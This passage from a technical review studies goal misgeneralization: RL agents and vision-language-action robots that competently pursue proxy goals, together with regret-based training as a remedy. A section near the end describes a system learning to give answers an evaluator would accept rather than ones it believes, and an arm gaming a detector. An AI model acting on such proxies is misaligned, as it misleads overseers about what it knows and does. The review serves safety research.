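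The actor and critic share the layers that process the image, and the critic's predictions guide the actor's training. They could still end up with different proxies because the difference never affected the reward in training, where the wall was solid and the level ended at the coin. Engineers therefore can't reliably infer a policy's goal from its critic. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could learn a wrong goal even from a critic that valued the right thing.

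### Measuring whether movements have a goal

Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization depends on whether an agent with a goal or a fixed-rule "device" better explains the recorded movements. Write τ for the recorded path. The two explanations give it the probabilities

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

where R ranges over possible rewards, d ranges over possible fixed rules, and η is the probability assigned to each before seeing the path.

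The calculation used a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Each possible reward was for reaching either one particular square or the actual goal, wherever it was. An agent was assumed to move towards its goal some or most of the time and at random otherwise, and the calculation averaged over every possible mixture of the two. A device chose its next move using only the type of square in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal).

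| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it came from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps from a new start, unless they meet a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

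A smaller number in the middle columns means the path is more probable under that explanation. The calculation correctly identifies the random wandering as a capability failure. But it gives the same 0.9999 to a path towards the wrong place and a path towards the right one, so we still need the intended reward to tell them apart.

This test is fairly easy because the researchers generated the paths with a script instead of recording trained policies, and a shortest path looks very different from a random walk. A clumsy robot arm that drifts roughly towards the wrong shelf would be harder to classify. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that it is generally hard to choose sensible starting probabilities for the possible rewards, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

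### An agent that trusted its partner

MEDAL-ADR is the agent described earlier that followed an "anti-expert" through coloured spheres in the wrong order. It is especially relevant to robotics because its developers trained it with automatic domain randomization, which Akkaya and colleagues had introduced for the robot hand, and because they did not intend it to learn a wrong goal.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022) describes how a DeepMind team developed the agent to pick up a task by watching another player. Its name, MEDAL-ADR, stands for the main parts of its design and training: memory, an expert to watch, "dropout" (the expert disappears for parts of an episode), an attention loss (extra training to keep track of where the expert is), and automatic domain randomization.

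The agent earned +1 for entering the next correct sphere and −1 for entering a wrong one. Each task had its own random order, and the reverse order also counted as correct. With five spheres, a random guess at the order had a 1 in 12 chance of being right, so watching the expert was valuable.

The randomization algorithm controlled seven quantities:

- the size of the world;
- the density of obstacles that the agent had to go around;
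- the density of obstacles that it had to jump over or crouch under;
- two settings for how bumpy the ground was;
- the expert's speed;
- how often the expert disappeared or came back.

The expert was a scripted bot that knew the correct order. Some of these changes meant it could disappear more often, but none made it demonstrate a wrong order, so the agent never trained with a partner that misled it.

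The agent was robust by ordinary standards. It trained only with bots but learned from recordings of a human player, and it coped with some worlds bumpier or more crowded than any in training. It could complete the task by following an expert whose movements contained 50% random noise, although the training experts had none.

But the agent kept following the expert even when the expert was wrong. In one episode, the bot demonstrated the correct order for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect one, and the agent continued to follow it. In another, the bot demonstrated an incorrect order and disappeared, and the agent kept repeating that order alone. The Cultural General Intelligence Team called this "objective misgeneralisation" and found it unsurprising, since the agent had met only near-perfect experts. The comparison with a random policy comes from Shah and colleagues, who later tested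 the agent with each type of partner on 100 random seeds.

The way the team used randomization may even have strengthened the proxy. Akkaya and colleagues' algorithm widened a range when the policy performed well. The team's version widened it when the agent benefited enough from the expert, which they measured as

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

Here E is the expert's score, and the other terms are the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout (A_full), for the first half (A_half) or not at all (A_solo). The formula gives about 0 for an agent that doesn't use the expert, about 0.75 for one that only follows, and about 1 for one that follows and then remembers the order. The algorithm made the tasks harder when this number rose above 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75.

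When the team trained an agent without this randomization, in a small flat world with four spheres, it first learned to follow the expert and then to remember the order. Eventually it became independent, trying out orders and using the reward to find the right one. The team wanted to study learning from others, so in their main experiments they deliberately prevented that last stage by using randomization to keep the agent in tasks where following the expert was the better strategy. An agent that checks an order against its reward can discover that its partner is wrong, though it might not.

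An agent that keeps copying its partner while its score falls has not learned the intended goal. One could object that the team wanted it to follow, but the reward was only ever for visiting the spheres in a correct order, and copying was useful only as a way to do that.

### Preferences that the training did not specify

Most of these tests offer an agent one alternative to the intended goal, but Brown and Young's maze experiments mapped preferences over many objects. Every training episode used a new 8-by-8 maze, while the target kept the same colour and shape throughout a stage of training. They trained 12 agents on one target each and produced another 96 by training copies of those agents on a second target.

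They then tested all 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each pair. The objects included a colour and two shapes that had not appeared in training. These agents had trained with only one object in the maze, so the reward had never specified which of two objects they should prefer.

The scores that Brown and Young fitted to these choices work like Elo ratings in chess. If V is an object's score, the predicted chance that the agent picks A over B is

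1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 200 points means a 76% chance that the agent chooses the higher-scoring option. If an agent preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores could reproduce its choices. The scores were 89.73% accurate on held-out pairs, averaged over a larger set of nearly 300 agents, some of which had also trained with a second object that earned no reward. This average excludes pairs where the agent had almost no preference.

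Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues' gem experiment suggested. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Together with Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, these findings suggest that which feature becomes the proxy depends on details such as how the game draws its objects, and that a general rule like "colour beats shape" won't predict it.

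Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When both targets were red, the second stage of training strengthened the preference for red, and the agent learned to value the new shape much less than it would have if trained from scratch.

Brown and Young built a model that predicts such preferences from the training history. It gives an object the value v = φ · Sw, where φ lists the object's colour and shape, w is a set of ten numbers that change during training, and S controls how readily each feature gains value. Training on a target raises its value and also changes the values of other objects. If w starts at zero and training continues until it settles, another object φ′ ends up with this fraction of the target φ_g's value:

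(φ′ · SSᵀφ_g) / (φ_g · SSᵀφ_g)

In the fitted model, training on a red cross gives a black cross about 69% of the red cross's value and a red ring about 25%. For the agents used for fitting, the model identified the agent's preferred object 79% or 88% of the time, depending on the treatment of episodes where the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training did 7 to 10 percentage points worse.

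This could matter for robot policies that start from a pretrained model, since fine-tuning might leave earlier preferences in place. The evidence for that is still limited, because Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and toy mazes. They also trained each agent with only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that changing the seed alone can change an agent's preference.

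### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

Researchers built most of these cases to show the failure. Langosco and colleagues chose training levels with an obvious proxy, then made test levels where that proxy would fail. CoinRun is a partial exception because the standard game already puts the coin at the end of each level, but they still designed the test to expose the problem. Shah and colleagues built the shield-collecting example, and say their deliberately designed examples provide little information about how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice. Brown and Young weren't trying to produce a failure, but they chose an artificial world in which the target's colour and shape never varied within a stage.

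Shah and colleagues classify the MEDAL-ADR case as one found "in the wild". Edward Hughes, one of the agent's developers, brought it to their attention. The case is good evidence that the failure can arise without anyone setting it up. We can't use it to estimate how often the failure occurs, because we don't know how many other agents people tested in a similar way without finding a wrong goal, or how many wrong goals they missed. People noticed this one only because someone gave the agent a misleading partner.

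A deployed system's failure rate depends on how likely training is to produce a proxy goal and how often the system meets situations where that proxy fails. The designed experiments deliberately make such situations common, so their results don't show how often they would occur in a warehouse or a kitchen. The chance of learning a particular proxy can also be small enough to miss. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed. Just one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, so a team that trained ten agents would almost certainly not have seen this behavior.

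Shah and colleagues suggest testing more systematically by varying features that stayed fixed during training and counting how many lead to goal misgeneralization. For the arm that fetches a cup, engineers could list everything that hardly changed in simulation, such as the shelf, the cup's colour and the length of an episode, then change them one at a time.

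## When does randomizing the training environment fix the goal, and when does it not?

Changing fixed features one at a time, as Shah and colleagues suggest, can reveal only proxy goals that depend on a feature somebody thought to list. It also doesn't specify how often each feature should change during training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked on both problems in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They proved that training on random situations can produce a policy with the wrong goal if situations where the right and wrong goals call for different behavior are too rare to affect its average score much. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, minimizing the policy's worst-case regret avoids this. They tested algorithms designed to minimize worst-case regret by searching for the situations a policy handles worst.

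### How often training separates the goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe each situation by its settings, such as the layout of a maze and where the cheese is. They define the goal separately, so they can score a policy in the same situation on either the intended goal or a proxy goal. A situation is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal there is also optimal for the intended goal. Training in such a situation can never penalize a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly.

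A situation is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than some amount C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. The words "at least one" matter when policies that are optimal for the proxy goal differ in their return on the intended goal. Suppose the intended goal is to fetch the cup and the proxy goal is to reach the left shelf, but the cup is on the right shelf and a crate blocks the left one. No policy can reach the left shelf, so every policy is optimal for the proxy goal, including one that fetches the cup and one that never moves.

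The share of distinguishing situations is α in training and β in deployment, with α smaller than β. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because a wrong goal then barely lowers performance in training but lowers it a great deal in deployment.

### The cup example in numbers

Suppose the robot arm earns 1 point for bringing back the cup and 0 otherwise. The cup is on the right shelf in 1% of training scenes (α = 0.01) and in 90% of scenes after deployment (β = 0.90). Three arms would score as follows.

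| Arm | Average score in training | Average score in deployment | Highest regret in any scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reaches for the left shelf | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Goes to the cup and never drops it | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Goes to the cup but drops it 2% of the time | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Practical training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average training score is within 0.02 of the best. All three arms fall within that margin. The arm that always reaches left even scores higher on average in training than the clumsy one, although the clumsy arm would be far more useful after deployment.

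Suppose the engineers also randomize friction, joint stiffness and lighting, independently of where the cup is. The cup is still on the right in 1% of scenes at every friction value, so an arm skilled enough to cope with the new conditions can still score 0.99 by always reaching left. Adding more scenes of the same kind doesn't change this, because a million scenes would include about 10,000 with the cup on the right, which would still make up only 1% of the average score.

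Those 10,000 scenes could be enough for a real network to learn the right goal, depending on how close training gets to the best score. Training to within 0.005 of that score would rule out the arm that always reaches left, which falls 0.01 short. The engineers could also put the cup on the right more often. If it were there in 10% of scenes, that arm would score 0.90, far outside the original tolerance of 0.02.

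Alternatively, training could use an adversary, an algorithm that searches for training scenes where the policy's regret is highest. The arm that always reaches left has a regret of 0 when the cup is on the left and 1 when it is on the right, so the adversary would choose scenes with the cup on the right. If training continued until no choice of scenes could raise the arm's regret above 0.02, then when the cup was on the right shelf, the arm would have to fetch it at least 98% of the time.

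This works only if the adversary controls the cup's position. If it controlled only friction and lighting, the arm's average regret would be 0.01 whatever it chose, so regret would provide no basis for choosing one scene over another.

### Why the average allows a wrong goal

The general results concern two training objectives. J(π, Λ) is the expected return of a policy π on the intended goal, averaged over a mix of situations Λ. G(π, Λ) is the policy's average regret over the same mix, and ε is the tolerance within which training may stop.

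Maximum expected value, the objective behind domain randomization, accepts any policy that satisfies

J(π, Λ_train) ≥ max_π′ J(π′, Λ_train) − ε

Minimax expected regret instead accepts any policy that satisfies

max_Λ G(π, Λ) ≤ min_π′ max_Λ G(π′, Λ) + ε

In the second condition, the adversary can choose any mix of the available situations, including a mix that contains only one.

For the first theorem, Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. They prove that if α ≤ ε, some policy satisfies the first condition yet pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, where its return on the intended goal is more than βC below the best possible.

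The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy goal perfectly in non-distinguishing situations, where it loses nothing, and in distinguishing situations it pursues the proxy goal in a way that loses more than C. Since it can lose at most 1 in any situation, its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of situations. For the cup, C can be any number below 1, which gives a shortfall of 0.90 in deployment.

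The theorem shows that a wrong goal is possible, but not how likely it is. An α above ε doesn't guarantee the right goal either. Suppose reaching for the wrong shelf first only delays the arm and lowers its score by 0.1 points. If this happened in 10% of training scenes, the average score would fall by only 0.01, which is within a tolerance of 0.02. The quantity to compare with ε is the share of distinguishing situations multiplied by the points the mistake loses in them.

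### Why low worst-case regret rules it out

The second theorem guarantees that every policy satisfying the regret condition comes within ε of the best possible return on the intended goal in deployment, whatever the mix of situations there. The proof has three steps.

1. The adversary could have chosen the deployment mix, so the policy's regret in deployment is no higher than its worst-case regret.
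2. Training has brought the worst-case regret to within ε of the lowest value any policy can achieve.
3. That lowest value is zero, because a policy that observes the complete settings can do the best thing in each situation.

The argument uses neither α nor the proxy goal, so engineers don't need to guess which wrong goal the policy might learn. The adversary only has to detect that the policy is doing worse than it could. If the adversary finds a mix whose regret is within δ of the worst, the guarantee weakens only to ε + δ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that any policy within ε of the best return on every possible mix must satisfy the regret condition.

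The adversary looks for high regret rather than low scores because the lowest scores come from impossible scenes, such as one where the cup is out of reach, and the arm learns nothing from them. An impossible scene has zero regret because no policy could have done better.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues trace these choices to older rules for deciding under ignorance in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). Domain randomization corresponds to Laplace's rule of treating all possibilities as equally likely, guarding against the lowest score to Wald's maximin rule, and guarding against the highest regret to Savage's rule.

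Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained policies against an adversary that looked for mazes where they scored low. For most training mixes, the agent could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the mazes the adversary kept, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting policies did badly even in ordinary mazes.

### How algorithms look for high regret

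Dennis and colleagues introduced unsupervised environment design, in which engineers say which settings can vary and an algorithm decides which values to train on. In one of their examples, a robot picks objects from a warehouse bin. Engineers may not know how the objects usually lie, but they can let the objects' positions vary.

The PAIRED algorithm trains an adversary alongside two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist. The adversary sets up a scene and both agents attempt it. The adversary and the antagonist each receive a reward equal to the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, an estimate of the protagonist's regret. As the protagonist masters the easy scenes, the adversary has to find harder ones that the antagonist can still solve.

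It is hard to train an adversary to build good scenes. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, found that in a car-racing simulation PAIRED often built simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. They proposed selecting from randomly generated scenes instead. Their algorithm, robust prioritized level replay, repeatedly does one of two things, chosen at random:

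- It draws new random scenes, runs the policy in them without updating it, and stores the scenes with the highest estimated regret.
- It draws scenes from the store, trains the policy on them, and updates their regret estimates.

The policy therefore trains only on scenes already selected for the store. Jiang and colleagues proved that if this process reaches an equilibrium, where neither the policy nor the selection of scenes can improve while the other stays fixed, the policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret. Also training on the new random scenes would weaken this guarantee, because they would push the policy towards doing well on average.

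*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduces ACCEL, an algorithm that adds a step. After training on a stored scene, ACCEL makes small random changes to it, estimates the regret of the changed version, and stores that version if its regret is high. This relies on similar scenes having similar regret. If random search has found one scene with the cup on the right, ACCEL can make many variations of it, whereas prioritized level replay gets another only when random search finds one.

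The guarantees apply only at equilibrium, which practical training may never reach, so they left open whether these algorithms would correct a wrong goal in practice.

### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization, prioritized level replay and ACCEL in three grid worlds based on Langosco and colleagues' games. In each, a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze with randomly placed walls, and the policy receives the whole maze as input.

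- In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese. The proxy goal is to reach the top left corner, where the cheese usually is.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the reward is again for the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish that it usually sits on. Touching the dish ends the episode even if the cheese is elsewhere.
- In Keys and Chests, the reward is for opening chests, and the proxy goal also values collecting keys. Ordinary mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests.

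The researchers varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They tested each policy on mazes that were almost all distinguishing. In the regret-based methods, this training share applied to the random mazes the adversary started from. The main version of ACCEL could make variations of a distinguishing maze but could not turn an ordinary maze into one.

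| World | Share at which domain randomization avoided the wrong goal | Results with regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | All avoided it at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | Most did better than randomization at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL with exact regret avoided it at every share above zero, but ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than randomization |

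ACCEL with exact regret was also robust in the other two worlds at every nonzero share the researchers tried. At the smallest share, only one random maze in 100,000 was distinguishing.

The low scores reflect wrong goals rather than lost skills. The policies still did well in ordinary mazes, and when they scored badly on the intended goal in distinguishing mazes, they scored well on the proxy goal. As the theory predicts, the adversaries chose distinguishing mazes more often than random sampling would have, except when they used estimated regret in Keys and Chests.

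The thresholds of 1% and 10% do not apply generally. In CoinRun, 2% was enough, and Langosco and colleagues did not try smaller shares. The threshold for Cheese on a Dish depends on how the policy receives its input. In the main experiment, the dish's position appeared in six input channels and the cheese's in one, which made the dish easier to learn. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the dish a single channel, all methods became somewhat robust, even at small shares.

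Longer training helped a little. The researchers trained policies on Cheese on a Dish with domain randomization for 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million. When 0.1% of the mazes were distinguishing, the policies gradually stopped pursuing the dish. This fits the first theorem, since more training should bring a policy closer to the best average score. At smaller shares, the extra steps helped less and less, and the policies still did worse than most regret-based policies did after 200 million steps.

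How far the cheese moves also matters. In a variant of Cheese in the Corner, the cheese left the corner in some training mazes but stayed within a small surrounding region. Domain randomization did badly for every size of region. The regret-based methods picked out the mazes where the cheese had moved, and in some cases produced policies that found cheese anywhere. But when the researchers tried 122 cheese positions in a single maze, some of the policies trained with these methods still failed at certain positions.

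Regret-based training took roughly twice as long per run because the algorithm also has to run the policy in mazes it does not train on. In a simulator, that extra time seems easier to accept than relying on luck to raise the share of distinguishing situations a hundredfold.

### When the adversary misjudges regret

To calculate regret, the adversary needs to know how well the best policy would do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated this exactly for their mazes by finding the shortest paths. In Keys and Chests, they checked 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. The best possible performance is rarely this easy to calculate for a robot arm handling cups.

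Their practical alternative takes the highest return any run has achieved in the same maze and subtracts the current policy's average return there. In the cup example, if no run has ever fetched the cup from the right shelf, the highest return and the current average are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is 1. The adversary would not select the scenes the arm needs to practise. The estimate becomes useful only once the arm has fetched the cup from the right shelf by chance.

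Such luck is fairly likely when a mouse only has to bump into cheese, but much less likely in a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, where the mouse has to collect keys and find the chests quickly. This is probably why estimated regret worked badly in Keys and Chests. ACCEL seems to have made the problem worse by producing variations of the mazes that scored highest on the faulty estimate.

*No Regrets* (2024) reports the same problem in a comparison of ways to choose training levels for a navigation task. An ideal version of regret, which scored only solvable levels by how often the agent failed, worked about as well as the paper's own method. The usual estimates of regret did worse. The failure score also did badly when unsolvable levels were included, because it selected them.

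The paper's own method selects levels by "learnability", which favours levels that the agent solves only some of the time. This may not correct a wrong goal. An arm that always reaches left never succeeds when the cup is on the right, so a learnability score might overlook those scenes too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied this approach for goal misgeneralization.

Another option is to train a separate policy for each situation and treat its score as the best achievable there. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a method and warns that it requires a lot of computation when learning takes many steps. Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot hand took years of simulated practice in just one simulator, so repeating that for thousands of simulators would be impractical.

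*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes inaccurate estimates of regret as a fundamental challenge for these methods. They can make the adversary concentrate on tasks that the agent fails by bad luck, or overlook tasks that the agent would learn from. Work on better estimates continues, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

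Abdel Sadek and colleagues are optimistic about the longer term because more capable AI systems should also make more capable adversaries. That is plausible, but Keys and Chests shows that a more flexible adversary can do more harm than good if its estimates are wrong. For now, the strongest results depend on exact regret values, which engineers usually won't have.

### What the guarantee assumes

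Even with a perfect adversary, the second theorem depends on assumptions that a robotics project may not meet.

The first assumption is that training can include distinguishing situations. The adversary must be allowed to move the cup, though nobody has to suspect that the arm is learning to reach left. Like Chen and colleagues' bound, the guarantee covers only situations that the simulator can produce, so if the simulator has no drawers, the guarantee wouldn't apply to a kitchen where the cups are in a drawer.

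An adversary that can create distinguishing situations doesn't need random sampling to find them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a version of ACCEL whose changes could move the cheese anywhere or swap the numbers of keys and chests. This version prevented goal misgeneralization even when the original training mix contained no distinguishing mazes, and it also worked with estimated regret. For robotics, this suggests that what the adversary can change may matter more than how often the original scenes vary it.

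The reward must also be correct in the situations that distinguish the intended goal from other goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. If the reward program checked only for a closed gripper above the left shelf, an arm that grasped air there would have no regret, so the adversary would gain nothing by moving the cup. An adversary could also make things worse, because it looks for situations where a much higher score is possible, and in some of those the high score may come from a bug in the reward or the simulated physics. Training would then teach the policy to exploit the bug.

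The third assumption is that the policy observes all the settings. This was true in the mazes, but robots can't see friction, and other objects may hide the cup. A policy then can't always do the best thing, so even the lowest achievable worst-case regret may be above zero.

Suppose some simulated scenes put the cup behind one of two closed doors, and the arm has time to open only one. Its best strategy against an adversary is to choose at random, which gives it a regret of 0.5. An arm that does this, but also fetches a visible cup from the right shelf only half the time, has the same worst-case regret. It therefore also satisfies minimax regret, even though it could do far better on the visible cups.

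For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. The policy's return in deployment is within ε + g of the best possible, where g is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest achievable regret on the deployment mix. If the doors never appear in deployment and the cup is always visible, g is 0.5, which is large enough that a policy with a wrong goal could still meet the guarantee.

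Hidden information can also stall training. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024), Beukman, Coward and colleagues showed that the adversary may keep choosing situations where regret can't fall further, such as the closed doors, while the policy stops improving elsewhere. They proposed a stricter objective that also requires good performance outside those situations. Their algorithm for it, ReMiDi, kept learning where ordinary minimax regret stalled. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement like this could restore the stronger guarantee, but did not test it on goal misgeneralization.

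### When no training situation separates the goals

Now suppose the cup is on the left shelf in every scene the simulator can produce. The arm might learn to fetch the cup or to fetch whatever is on the left shelf. Both goals require the same actions in every scene, so either policy has zero regret and an adversary can't find a scene where regret is high. More training doesn't help, because both policies already have a perfect score.

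Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove a general result about this case in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. The goals diverge substantially if, on some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly on the first. Their lemma applies to any training method that might produce any agent that behaves optimally throughout training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one, such a method may produce an agent whose goal misgeneralizes.

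The proof uses an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly everywhere. Because the environment is ambiguous, the agent's behaviour in training is also optimal for the intended goal, so the method provides no basis for rejecting it. Outside training, the agent does very badly on the intended goal but remains fully capable of pursuing the second.

The argument depends largely on the assumption that training might produce *any* optimal agent, but a real network and training algorithm may happen to favour the intended goal. Brown and Young try to predict which goal an agent will pursue in an unfamiliar environment from how it was trained. Their success in toy mazes suggests that the outcome is not arbitrary, but they also point out how little researchers know about how successive stages of training shape an agent's later behaviour. Until such predictions work for robots, engineers can't count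 on the arm learning to fetch cups just because that goal seems more natural to people.

Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to a proxy goal that can arise whenever something other than the truth determines the reward. They are mainly concerned with AI systems that answer questions. If an evaluator judges every answer correctly in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, the system may learn to give the answers the evaluator would accept rather than the ones it believes. In one of their examples, a system learns to check code from an engineer who labels every training example correctly but would miss subtle faults in harder code. The system could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would judge it correct, and the training data fit both.

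The same could happen with a robot arm that is rewarded when a camera program detects that it is holding a cup. If the program makes no mistakes in training, "fetch the cup" and "make the program detect a cup" call for the same behaviour. They call for different behaviour only in situations where the program is wrong, and there it would reward the second goal. Adding those situations to training would therefore reinforce this proxy goal, whether random sampling or an adversary supplied them. To correct it, the engineers would need another source of reward for those situations, such as one based on the cup's actual position in the simulator.

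## Have robots been seen competently doing the wrong task?

Yes, robot policies that take written instructions often skilfully carry out a task they have practised instead of the one they were told to do. Several groups documented this in 2026, mostly in simulation but also on physical arms. Some cases closely fit the definition of goal misgeneralization, but others may be capability failures that only look purposeful.

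The policies are vision-language-action models, which learn from demonstrations instead of a reward. Each demonstration pairs an instruction with a recording of a robot carrying it out, and training adjusts the policy to reproduce the recorded movements. Because the instruction names the goal, researchers can change the goal without changing the scene.

### A new instruction in a familiar scene

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Vision Overrides Language* with LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Researchers normally train and test policies on the same LIBERO tasks. The new benchmark, LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual"), keeps the scenes but gives instructions for 50 other tasks that are possible there, such as picking up an object that used to be part of the background. The team ran each policy 50 times on each task and recorded whether the gripper touched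 the object named in the instruction and whether the arm completed the instructed task. They also recorded both measures for the task that the policy had been trained on in that scene.

| Policy | Touched the named object | Completed the instructed task | Touched the old task's object | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
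| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT almost never did what it was told when given new instructions, though it succeeded 97.1% of the time on the tasks it had practised with their usual instructions. π0.5, a newer model from Physical Intelligence, did better but still completed the practised task more than four times as often as the one it was told to do.

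π0.5 usually went for the wrong object, and it was also clumsier with the right one. It completed the old task about 93% of the time after touching that task's object, but completed the new task only about 43% of the time after touching the newly named object.

### Why the instruction makes so little difference

Fang and colleagues also ran the policies on the original LIBERO tasks without instructions. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1% of the time and π0.5 51.7%, because the camera image alone was often enough to identify the task they had been trained on in that scene. π0 succeeded only 18.5% of the time, so it relied more on the instruction.

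The exception was LIBERO-Goal, a group of tasks that all take place in the same scene. All three policies succeeded there at least 95% of the time with instructions, but about 10% of the time or less without them. OpenVLA-OFT was a single network trained on all of LIBERO, so the same network followed instructions in the scene where it had needed them during training and mostly ignored them elsewhere, which is hard to explain as a general inability to understand language.

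Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, found the same pattern when they trained policies without instructions from the start. On the three groups of LIBERO tasks where each scene has one task, these policies succeeded between 86.0% and 99.6% of the time, close to policies trained with instructions. On LIBERO-Goal they fell to 9.8%. The explanation that Lian and colleagues give starts from how people collect robot data. An operator usually repeats one task in one scene, so the scene predicts the instruction. They express this as

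I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much the action a depends on the instruction ℓ once the camera image v is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction still is once the image is known. If every scene has exactly one instruction, the right side is zero, so the demonstrations contain no evidence that the instruction matters. The bound applies only to the training data. A policy can still respond to a new instruction because of what its language model learned before robot training, as π0.5 sometimes does.

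Visual variety does not fix this. Lian and colleagues trained policies on simulated humanoid demonstrations with varied images but few tasks. On 24 test tasks, a policy without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for one with instructions. The images varied, but the task was still predictable from the scene, as the cup's location would be if the room were repainted and the cup stayed on the same shelf.

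A policy that ignores a new instruction might simply be unable to carry it out. To check, Fang and colleagues took the 15 LIBERO-CF tasks that involve former background objects, removed the old task's object from each scene and repeated the instructions. Averaged over three policies, success doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%. π0.5 rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so in a large share of its failures it had the skill and used it on something else. OpenVLA-OFT rose only from 1.1% to 14.4%, which leaves its ability to do the new tasks in doubt. (Removing an object also makes a scene less cluttered, so some of the improvement may have come from that. Removing an unrelated object would have been a useful control.)

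### Three identical cups

The physical trials used a Franka arm running π0.5. For each scene, the researchers recorded 20 demonstrations of one task and one of each of two other tasks. After fine-tuning the policy on these demonstrations, they gave each instruction ten times, moving the objects between trials.

One scene had three identical white cups in a row, and the robot was well practised at picking up the middle one. This real robot resembles the hypothetical arm that reaches for the left shelf. The table gives successful pickups out of attempts.

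| Instruction | Middle cup | Left cup | Right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the middle cup | 9 of 10 | none tried | none tried |
| Pick up the left cup | 8 of 8 | 1 of 2 | none tried |
| Pick up the right cup | 7 of 7 | none tried | 3 of 3 |

When told to pick up the left or right cup, the arm took the middle one in 15 of 20 trials and never dropped it. The cups were identical, so the arm didn't choose the wrong one because the requested cup was harder to grip.

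Another scene had an apple, a banana and a tray. The arm had practised putting the apple on the tray and then the banana. When told to put only the apple there, it also added the banana in 8 of 10 trials. This is a slightly different kind of competent failure, because the arm first did what it was told.

The same robot also failed while attempting the right task. When told to put a cup in a basket, it tried to do so in all ten trials but succeeded in two. If the researchers had reported only success rates, 10% for the left cup and 20% for the basket, the two problems would have looked much the same.

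### Strengthening the instruction

Fang and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual action guidance, changes the policy's output while it runs. At each step they calculate two movements, a_ℓ with the instruction and a_0 from the camera images alone, and then exaggerate the difference:

a = a_0 + ω (a_ℓ − a_0)

Setting ω to 1 gives the original policy; the value used for π0.5 was 1.5. The movement a_0 can come from the same policy with the instruction left out, or from a second policy trained without instructions. The second policy worked better. With it, π0.5 completed the new LIBERO-CF tasks 21.7% of the time instead of 13.2%, and the old ones 36.2% instead of 60.9%. Wrong tasks therefore fell by 24.7 percentage points, while right ones rose by 8.5.

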